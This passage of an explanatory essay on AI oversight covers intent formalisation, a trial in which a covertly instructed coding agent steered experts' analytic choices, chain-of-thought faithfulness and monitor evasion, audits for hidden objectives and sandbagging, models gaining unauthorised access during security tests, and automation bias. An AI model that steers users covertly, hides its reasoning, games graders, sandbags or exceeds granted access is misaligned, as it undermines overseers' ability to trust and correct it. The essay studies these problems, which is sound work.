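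### Turning a wish into a specification

If computers are good at comparing an output with a specification, one approach is to write better specifications. Research on this is often called intent formalisation. It aims to turn a loose request into tests or formal statements that a computer can check.

One method is to ask people about specific examples. Suppose a shop manager asks for a program that removes duplicate customers from a list. A language model drafts several interpretations of the request, and a separate program looks for a case where they give different results, such as two entries with the same email address but different phone numbers. The manager says what should happen to these two entries, which rules out some of the interpretations, and the separate program looks for another case. If each answer rules out half of the remaining interpretations, four questions are enough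 to narrow 16 down to one.

The manager does not have to read or write code, and people can often judge an example even when they could not have stated the rule. But the questions resolve only the differences between readings the model generated. If all 16 readings would merge a husband and wife who share an email address, the manager will not be asked about that case. The manager's answers may also change, since people often work out what they want by looking at results. Some users in the Microsoft studies of agent runs shifted their criteria in this way.

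A formal specification can cover infinitely many cases at once, but somebody has to read it. For example, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used file compression program, into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI system then proved that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original for any data under a gigabyte, at every compression level.

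This is an important guarantee, and no set of tests could establish it. However, the theorem does not require the files to get smaller, so a program that "compresses" a file by copying it unchanged would also satisfy it, provided the decompressor copied it back. The theorem also covers only the new compressor paired with the new decompressor, so it does not show whether other people's software can open the files. The test suite makes such faults unlikely in the translation. But someone who hears only that the AI system "proved the code correct" does not know which properties the proof covers.

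The theorem is only three lines long, so it takes far less work to read than the program. The reviewer can leave thousands of lines to the computer and concentrate on whether those three express what the users need. Epoch AI divides the work the same way in a benchmark of open mathematical problems. It states each conjecture in Lean and accepts only a formal proof of the conjecture or of its negation. Because Lean rejects any incorrect proof, the remaining risk is that the conjecture was stated incorrectly.

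### An agent with a hidden preference

So far the principal's wishes have been fixed, though hard to find out. Much expert work also involves choices on which the principal has no settled view. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

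They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The Chinese news report 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) sets out the task. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to everyone or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth extending, but the board had not defined productivity. On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices:

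| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time between farms with and without the service | Compare the farms' levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms | Only those enrolled | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |

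A competent analyst could defend either option each time, but the choices can change the result. If the service raises yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs by 4%, yield per hectare easily clears the board's threshold, but yield per unit of cost rises by only 1.9%, which falls short.

The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side.

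On the four analytical choices, participants ended up on the agent's side 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be 50%. The researchers had registered four estimates in advance, although by then 17 participants had already started:

| What the researchers estimated | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical choices | +72 points | below 0.001 |
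| Choosing a final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Giving up a position already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

About 86% of participants chose an option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% chose it when the agent favoured the other. The 72 points are the difference between these figures, so they express the same result as the 86%. In the last row, 60% of people who had already taken a side switched when the agent then argued for the other side.

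The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and could be due to chance. But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the four choices determine the estimate and the estimate feeds into the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the 86%, but the arithmetic of the threshold makes the result plausible.

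Afterwards the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that nobody guessed the agent's position had been fixed beforehand, and that participants who followed the agent on every choice were as sure of their recommendation as the rest. More experienced participants were not reliably better at resisting the agent's influence, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

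The same article includes a comparison that favours the agent. Of the analyses done without AI, 55% had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. This part of the study does not appear to have been randomised. 新智元 reports that the researchers recruited 61 analysts, of whom 50 used the AI agent and 11 chose not to, so the 55% would be six of those 11. So large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but people who turn down an AI agent may differ from the others in skill, habits or patience. The comparison suggests that the agent prevented errors, but it does not show how many.

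Even if the agent did prevent most errors, the analyses might not have matched what anyone intended. KIberblick observes that a review which looks only for errors would find nothing wrong with the choices the agent had steered, since both options were defensible. Stephen Turner, a data scientist, writes on his blog, in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls its author barely considered.

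An AI system that suggests a dose cannot alter the drug reference a reviewer checks it against. But reviewers checking whether an output fits their intent often have only their own wishes to compare it with, and in the trial the agent changed those wishes during the work. An analyst who at first preferred yield per hectare, but switched to yield per unit of cost after hearing the agent's case, would be satisfied with an analysis based on the second measure. Asking the analyst at the end, "Is this what you wanted?", cannot reveal the change. That would require a record of what the analyst wanted before the agent gave its view. Often no such record could exist, because in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one.

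### Was it wrong to be persuaded?

The 60% of participants in the trial who switched sides may simply have been open-minded. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, so they had reason to listen to advice. The agent gave honest reasons for a defensible option, and a participant who found them convincing was arguably doing what a good analyst should.

This is hard to accept for the results as a whole, because the coin flip decided which case the agent presented. If participants had weighed the reasons on both sides, the coin flip would have made little difference. Instead, they nearly always chose the option the agent argued for. The agent gave good reasons for that option but seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other, and in 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether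 participants were persuaded or just went along.

Following the agent's suggestion can also be sensible when an analyst has no preference between two defensible methods, since it saves time and overrides nobody's wishes. This defence works best for choices that have little effect on the result. It is weaker here because any one of the four choices could move the estimate across the board's threshold, and the result mattered a great deal to the board.

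The more practical doubt is whether agents behave this way outside the experiment. The researchers told their agents to take a side, whereas ordinary agents get no such instruction. The experiment also used only one task, with invented data. The 86% is therefore best read as a measure of how far people follow an agent that argues for one side, not as an estimate of how often agents do so.

However, agents also have preferences of their own. Without instructions on what to favour, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This does not show that it would have argued for them as hard as the instructed agents did. But if it argued half as well, many teams using the same model would make the same choices and might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

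*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) suggests that an opinion in the prompt does not necessarily bias an agent's analysis. It builds on an earlier project in which many research teams analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis of that project found that the researchers' own beliefs about immigration explained much of the variation in their estimates. When the experimenters gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief in the prompt, the agents' average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. However, these agents had no human analyst to persuade, and their prompts expressed a belief about immigration rather than naming a method to defend.

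The human teams in that project also show that an analysis done without AI reflects the analyst's own leanings, which may be no closer to the principal's than the agent's are. But analysts' leanings differ, so a reader can compare several teams to see how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. The reader loses that information if all the teams follow one agent.

### When there is no single intent

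All of this assumes that the principal wants something definite, and critics can fairly object that people often don't. Their wishes conflict and change, and many form only when they see the result. Michael Schrage, whose argument the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises, goes further and considers alignment with a person's wishes the wrong goal. An agent that perfectly matches what someone wanted yesterday could keep that person from becoming someone who wants other things.

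Institutions make the difficulty worse. Suppose the cooperative's board has three members, who rank the possible decisions like this:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extend | One-year trial | Discontinue |
| B | One-year trial | Discontinue | Extend |
| C | Discontinue | Extend | One-year trial |

A and C prefer extending the service to a one-year trial. A and B prefer a trial to discontinuing it, and B and C prefer discontinuing it to extending it. Whatever an analyst recommends, two of the three members would have preferred something else, so the board has no collective intent even though each member's intent is clear. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

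In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches, all of which their own projects had once accepted. The artificial set-up or changes in standards since then may explain part of this, and METR also sees some subjectivity in the decisions. If maintainers disagree with their own project's past decisions, even a careful reviewer will sometimes be wrong about what its maintainers want.

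But the same maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least four fifths of the way to acceptable. They disagreed mostly about whether a nearly acceptable patch was good enough. People who want different things can still agree that an output is unacceptable, and a reviewer can reliably stop such outputs even when nobody can say which of the rest is best. For example, the traveller to Rome may not know whether to prefer a morning or an afternoon flight, but does not want to land at two in the morning with a baby.

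Institutions can also create an intent where there was none. A board can vote, put one person in charge of a decision or adopt a written policy, and a reviewer can then check an output against the result. The result may be arbitrary, as it would have to be for the three board members above, but it gives the reviewer a standard that the AI system did not supply, provided the board decided before the system argued for an answer.

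If no such decision exists, the reviewer has nothing to check the output against and would be making the choice for the principal. The cooperative's board had never decided what it meant by productivity, so an analyst who approved the agent's definition settled that question for the board. The analyst could instead have reported the gain under both definitions and asked the board which one it cared about.

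## Checking what the AI system was trying to do

In the farming trial, the analysts could check the agent's code and figures, but they could not tell from either why it preferred one measure of productivity to another. A system's aim matters mainly for outputs the reviewer has not seen yet, because an agent that gives good advice for a bad reason may give bad advice later.

### Good aims and wrong outputs

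The usual starting point is alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which defines an AI system as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment". It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. If the assistant believed that the person liked apples, the assistant was aligned but made a mistake. Knowing more about the person would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned.

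Suppose a clinic asks an agent to find the cheapest gloves that meet a safety standard. The agent recommends supplier A, whose gloves meet the standard.

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trying to do what the clinic wants | A is the cheapest | The agent used an old price list, and B is now cheaper |
| The agent is trying to win business for A | A happens to be the cheapest | B is cheaper, and the agent passed over it |

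A buyer who looks up the prices can tell which column the recommendation belongs in, but not which row. The recommendation may be identical in all four cells. A new price list would correct the honest agent's mistake, but the other agent would keep recommending A however much A's prices rose.

Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He also argues that a system does not necessarily aim at whatever its training rewarded. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people do not generally set out to have as many descendants as possible. So even if a developer trained the glove agent on customers' ratings, this would not establish that the agent is trying to get high ratings.

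### What "trying" can mean without a mind

Some researchers define intention through choices and their consequences, which avoids the question of whether the system has experiences. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) offer a counterfactual test in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done instead, they assume that it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

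The test separates intended results from side effects. In the trolley problem, a bystander pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one person. The bystander would have pulled the lever even if the side track had been empty, so the death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the collision with the one person stops the trolley. The bystander would have no reason to pull the lever if it did not cause that collision, so the collision is intended.

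Now take an agent that deletes a log file, the running record of what a program has done. Deleting it frees disk space and also removes the evidence of an error the agent made. Say that deleting costs the agent 1 unit of effort, that achieving something it is after is worth 10 units, and that keeping the file is worth 0. Three agents with different aims would choose as follows:

| Situation | Wants space | Wants to hide the error | Wants both |
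|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | Deletes (9) | Deletes (9) | Deletes (19) |
| Deleting would free no space | Keeps (−1) | Deletes (9) | Deletes (9) |
| Evidence of the error would survive | Deletes (9) | Keeps (−1) | Deletes (9) |
| Neither effect | Keeps (−1) | Keeps (−1) | Keeps (−1) |

The figures in brackets show what deleting the file would be worth. The agent that wants space may know that the evidence will disappear, but it would have deleted the file anyway, so it did not intend to hide anything. The last column is a problem for the rough version of the test, because taking away either effect alone does not change that agent's choice, so it would seem to intend neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this in their full definition by also considering several effects together.

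In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues build on this idea with a test of intent. An agent acts to bring about an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose an administrator has just added a large disk. The agent that wanted space now gains nothing by deleting the log, while the agent that wanted to hide the error still deletes it. Ward and colleagues also use this approach to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour, so an investigator doesn't need to extract a utility function from the system.

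Both accounts are simplified. Real systems do not always choose consistently, and a choice that changes when someone adds a disk may have changed for an unrelated reason. An agent might also pursue one goal for the sake of another, such as freeing space to finish a task and finishing the task to get a good rating. Still, the tests give the reviewer's question a definite meaning. The question is hard to answer because all three agents do the same thing in the situation that occurred.

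### Can a single output reveal the aim?

The case against judging aims from outputs has three premises:

1. A single output is compatible with several aims.
2. The reviewer sees only that output and the system's own account of it.
3. The account may leave out what actually caused the output.

If so, reviewing one output cannot settle what the system was trying to do.

The first premise is true, but some outputs are much stronger evidence of an agent's aim than others. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is disposed to hide its errors. Such an agent would delete this log in half of all runs, and an ordinary agent would do so in 1%. After seeing the deletion, the reviewer should raise the probability of a bad aim from 0.1% to about 4.8%. That is enough to justify an investigation, although an innocent explanation remains far more likely. If the agent keeps the log, the probability falls only to about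 0.05%. When bad aims are rare and seldom show, a reviewer can therefore learn much more from one suspicious output than from one sound output.

Even when an AI system does something dramatic, its intent can be unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had wrongly been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim, according to Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had the full transcripts, and what the models had done was not in dispute.

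The second premise describes how organisations usually arrange review, but they could arrange it differently. An action trace can show that the agent checked the free disk space just before deleting the log, which supports the innocent explanation. Investigators with more access can rerun the agent under changed conditions, search its training data or examine its internal activity. But they are then investigating the system, and the original output is one piece of evidence among many.

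People can often prevent harm without knowing what the AI system was trying to do. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on a test in which an agent took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A human reviewer stopped one harmful contribution by the agent. To do so, the reviewer had to recognise the harm but did not need to know the reason for it.

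### What models write about their reasons

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like ideal evidence for a reviewer who wants to know why a system did something. A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the real causes of the answer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* describes a 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who added hints to exam questions to see whether models would acknowledge being influenced by them. A hint might be that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model's answer changes when a hint is added, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention the hint. When hints changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time.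 For hints that involved something improper, such as unauthorised access to the answers, the rates were 29% and 20%.

The researchers also let models learn to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. The models disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. Further training improved faithfulness at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on a harder set.

The Decoder also reports that Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer than its faithful ones, at 2,064 tokens (word fragments) against 1,439, and takes this as a sign of considerable effort to mislead. The length rules out the possibility that the model had no room to mention the hint. It doesn't establish that the model was trying to conceal anything, which would require separate evidence about its aim.

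These models are now old, and the hints were so simple that a model could use them without any written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Models that needed written reasoning to complete a harmful task could hide their purpose from a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Later that year, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

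The two sets of results are compatible because Chen and colleagues asked whether the reasoning mentions a particular cause, while Guan and colleagues asked whether it contains enough to expose bad behaviour. Reasoning can omit the cause and still expose the behaviour, just as a doctor's notes can omit why the doctor first thought of a diagnosis and still let a colleague spot malpractice.

However, developers can destroy the evidence in a model's written reasoning by training on it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model penalised for writing down plans to cheat could learn to cheat without writing them down. Developers may also destroy this evidence by accident. Outside reviewers' questions once helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make the reasoning harder to monitor.

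The third premise therefore holds in its modest form, that an account *may* leave out the cause. A written plan to deceive is strong evidence of a bad aim, because an honest system would rarely write one. If the chain of thought shows no sign of a bad aim, that is weaker evidence of a good one, and how much weaker depends on the task and the system's training.

### Cases that pull aims apart

A better way to learn what a system is trying to do is to put it in situations where different aims lead to different choices. The clinic could wait until A is no longer the cheapest supplier, or give the agent an invented price list on which B is cheaper. If the agent still recommends A once, it may have made a mistake, but if it does so on 20 such lists, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

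*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) tests whether a model is trying to please its grader or to do what its users or developers want. During training, an automatic grader scores the model's work, and the two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so good behaviour doesn't reveal which one the model is pursuing. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which had not included safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions favoured the grader more.

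This is much stronger evidence about an aim than any single answer could be. The researchers changed the situation as the counterfactual tests require, and the comparison across stages suggests that reinforcement learning itself strengthened the tendency. However, they had to implant the beliefs, and a model may treat an implanted belief differently from one it acquired normally. The result also concerns one training run and does not show whether any particular answer by o3 was an attempt to please a grader.

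All tests of this kind assume that the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that models have increasingly learned to distinguish tests from real use. An agent that wanted to hide errors could avoid tampering with logs whenever the set-up looked artificial. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of the model. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

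### Evidence from inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to get around this problem by studying the network's internal activity, which a system may be less able to disguise than its words. Ideally, they would have a complete account of how the network arrives at an output, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that this has proved difficult, and that the team is moving towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Translating internal activity into ordinary text has been more successful. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

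A translation of this kind is another account, produced by a tool instead of by the system under review. It can be wrong, but its errors may differ from those in the chain of thought. If the written reasoning mentions only disk space and the translated activity repeatedly mentions the error, an investigator has good reason to look further. If both mention only disk space, the agreement is some evidence that the system had no concealed aim, provided someone has measured how often the translation misses one.

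### Audits of a planted aim

It is hard to measure how often any method misses a bad aim. Hospitals can learn that a reviewer overlooked a wrong dose by following up the patient, but there is no similar way to follow up an AI system's aim. When investigators examine a system and find nothing, the system may be harmless or they may have missed something, and years of good behaviour fit both explanations. Catching a bad aim does not help much either, because the catch rate also depends on how many others went unnoticed. Researchers therefore plant an aim in a system and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

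In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues first taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that predict human ratings during training. One such error was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate was unsuitable. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited errors it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a set of habits.

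Four teams then looked for concerning behaviour and its causes. Three had access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) and its training data, and all three found the aim. They used a mix of interpretability tools, searches through the data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim.

This suggests that access matters, but only one team went without it, and that team may just have been less lucky. The training data also discussed the supposed errors in plain English, so a team could find the aim by searching the data. There might be no such text for an aim that emerged by accident. Every team examined the same altered model, so we can't tell from the study how often they would have wrongly flagged a harmless one.

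*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, some that sandbagged under certain conditions and some that were harmless, and a second team tried to identify which were which. The second team could not reliably tell them apart, even though it could examine the models' internal activity and retrain them. Training a model on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

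*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The models did not admit to these behaviours when asked directly. An AI investigator did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways, although interpretability tools sometimes helped. This contrasts with the result of Marks and colleagues, whose only unsuccessful team was the one limited to questioning. The two studies used different investigators, models and planted behaviours, so neither settles how much access an audit needs.

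Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from written documents were easier to expose than models that had learned it from demonstrations. A catch rate for planted aims may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for aims that arise by themselves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a bad aim, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit catches 75% of such aims, the remaining risk is 2.7%. If it catches 75% of planted aims but only 30% of those that arise by themselves, the remaining risk is 7.2%.

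### How far outside experts can rule out bad aims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a detailed attempt to argue that a developer's models have no dangerous aims. One of its claims is that severe misalignment which pervades a model's behaviour, and which nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support the claim:

| Evidence | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment |
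|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| Overall claim | Very unlikely |

Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% chance of misalignment, and each of two findings is four times as likely for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. If the findings are independent, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If the second only repeats the first, it falls to about 5.9%. A model that recognises tests could produce reassuring results in several of them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

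METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. But METR based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on their training or the safeguards around them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

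Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. More access might have made them more confident in either direction, so their doubts do not prove that outside experts can never rule out bad aims.

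Limited access is only part of the explanation. In March, METR had reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version and other private evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. Both reviews accepted the conclusion about risk but doubted that the tests would detect misalignment.

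Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to ask outside experts to verify companies' safety claims. They should first produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions without relying on the investigators' judgement.

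### Assessing the system, and the conditions of its work

Correctness can change from one output to the next, so a hospital has to check each draft or a sample of them. An AI system's aim is a lasting tendency that affects many outputs, and every copy of a model has the same weights, so it makes more sense to investigate the system thoroughly than to ask each reviewer to guess its aim from a single draft. A bank similarly checks a cashier's background before hiring and counts the till every evening.

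Anthropic's response to the cybersecurity incidents shows how many transcripts this kind of check can require. Its initial scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A human reviewer could not have read that many transcripts, and reading a single one would not have shown how rare the behaviour was.

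The assessment has to cover more than the model. In the farming trial, the same model produced arguments for opposite sides depending on its hidden instructions. Anthropic's report also distinguishes misalignment that appears only in certain contexts from pervasive misalignment. An organisation that changes an agent's instructions, tools or underlying model may therefore need to repeat at least part of the assessment.

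Some philosophers doubt that verifying alignment should be the goal, and start from how people delegate to one another. Inkeri Koskinen points out that scientists constantly depend on results they cannot replicate, and argues that this works because scientists can hold each other accountable. For Koskinen, people can rely on an AI system for limited purposes but cannot trust it as scientists trust each other, because nobody can hold it responsible. On another view, delegation does need trust, but of a less demanding kind. People could safely delegate to a system that can handle cases its rules don't settle, does so predictably, and makes mistakes they can find and correct. This view draws on Kate Vredenburgh's work on officials who have to use discretion when a rule does not fit the case.

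For many tasks this is good practical advice. If the company keeps a copy of every deleted log for 30 days, an agent cannot hide an error by deleting the log, and the company no longer needs to know why the agent deleted it. Similarly, METR's conclusion in October rested more on the models' limited capabilities than on any proof that their aims were good.

But predictability and openness to correction are also tendencies of the system, so people have to test for them just as they would for an aim. A system that recognises tests could appear predictable and accept every correction until it had something to gain by resisting. Backups also help only where mistakes are reversible. If the agent can send money abroad or release a patient's records, a 30-day backup could not undo the damage, and the principal again depends on what the agent is trying to do.

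## Automation bias: how AI advice changes a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer is supposed to add an independent judgement to an AI system's output, but most reviewers see the output before making up their minds. In the farming trial, analysts went along with an agent when either choice was defensible. Automation bias is more serious, because it leads people to accept errors they had the evidence to catch. Its strength is disputed. Some well-known experiments cannot separate the effect of AI advice from the effect of wrong advice in general, and some groups of experts give AI advice too little weight.

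### Two kinds of error, and some neighbouring ideas

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, while studying automation in aircraft cockpits. They defined it as using automation as a mental shortcut, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing" (quoted in Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*).

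Automation bias causes errors of commission and errors of omission. If an AI tool marks healthy tissue on a head scan as a bleed and the radiologist therefore reports a bleed, that is an error of commission. If the tool leaves a real bleed unmarked and the radiologist therefore overlooks it, that is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because the log contains no bad advice that the radiologist followed.

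Complacency is a closely related problem of attention. A complacent radiologist has stopped looking properly at unmarked areas because the tool is usually right, and is complacent even on days when the tool makes no mistakes. Anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first figure they see, is more general than automation bias because that figure can come from a machine, a colleague or a roll of the dice.

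Automation bias is hard to distinguish from justified trust. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, an AI system is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds are 6 to 1 that the AI system is right. A physician who always defers to the system will repeat all of its errors but still be right more often than one who never defers. Following wrong advice therefore shows bias only if the reviewer gave the advice more weight than it deserved.

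Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In simplified form, their model is:

log(odds after advice) = a × log(odds from own evidence) + b × log(strength of advice)

The strength of the advice is how many times more likely the advice is when the disease is present than when it is absent, given what the reviewer already knows. A reviewer who combines the evidence correctly has a = b = 1. A reviewer shows automation bias if b is larger than a, and "automation neglect" if b is smaller.

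Suppose a radiologist reads a scan and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI tool then gives a warning that is three times as likely for a patient with the disease as for one without it. The odds should rise to 3 to 4, a chance of 43%. If the radiologist gives the warning twice its proper weight (a = 1, b = 2), the chance rises to 69%, and they think disease is more likely than not. If they give it half its proper weight (a = 1, b = ½), the chance rises only to 30%.

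Neglect is close to what Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had also seen it forecast better than a person. The two biases can occur in the same profession and perhaps in the same person. For example, a radiologist may trust a new tool too much until it makes an obvious mistake, then trust it too little.

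### Evidence from simulated flights

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students flew a simple simulated aircraft and had to keep it on course while watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

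On the few occasions when the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. The aid had made students worse at noticing these events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Mosier and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning while the other instruments showed a normal engine. The pilots shut the engine down, and about two thirds later remembered other signs of fire that had not appeared.

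Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention. They found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

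Automation bias might be expected to affect reviewers of AI outputs less than pilots, because a pilot who relies on a computer to monitor the gauges has other things to do, while a reviewer may have no task but checking. A 2025 trial with physicians tested a version of this idea.

### Physicians with a faulty chatbot

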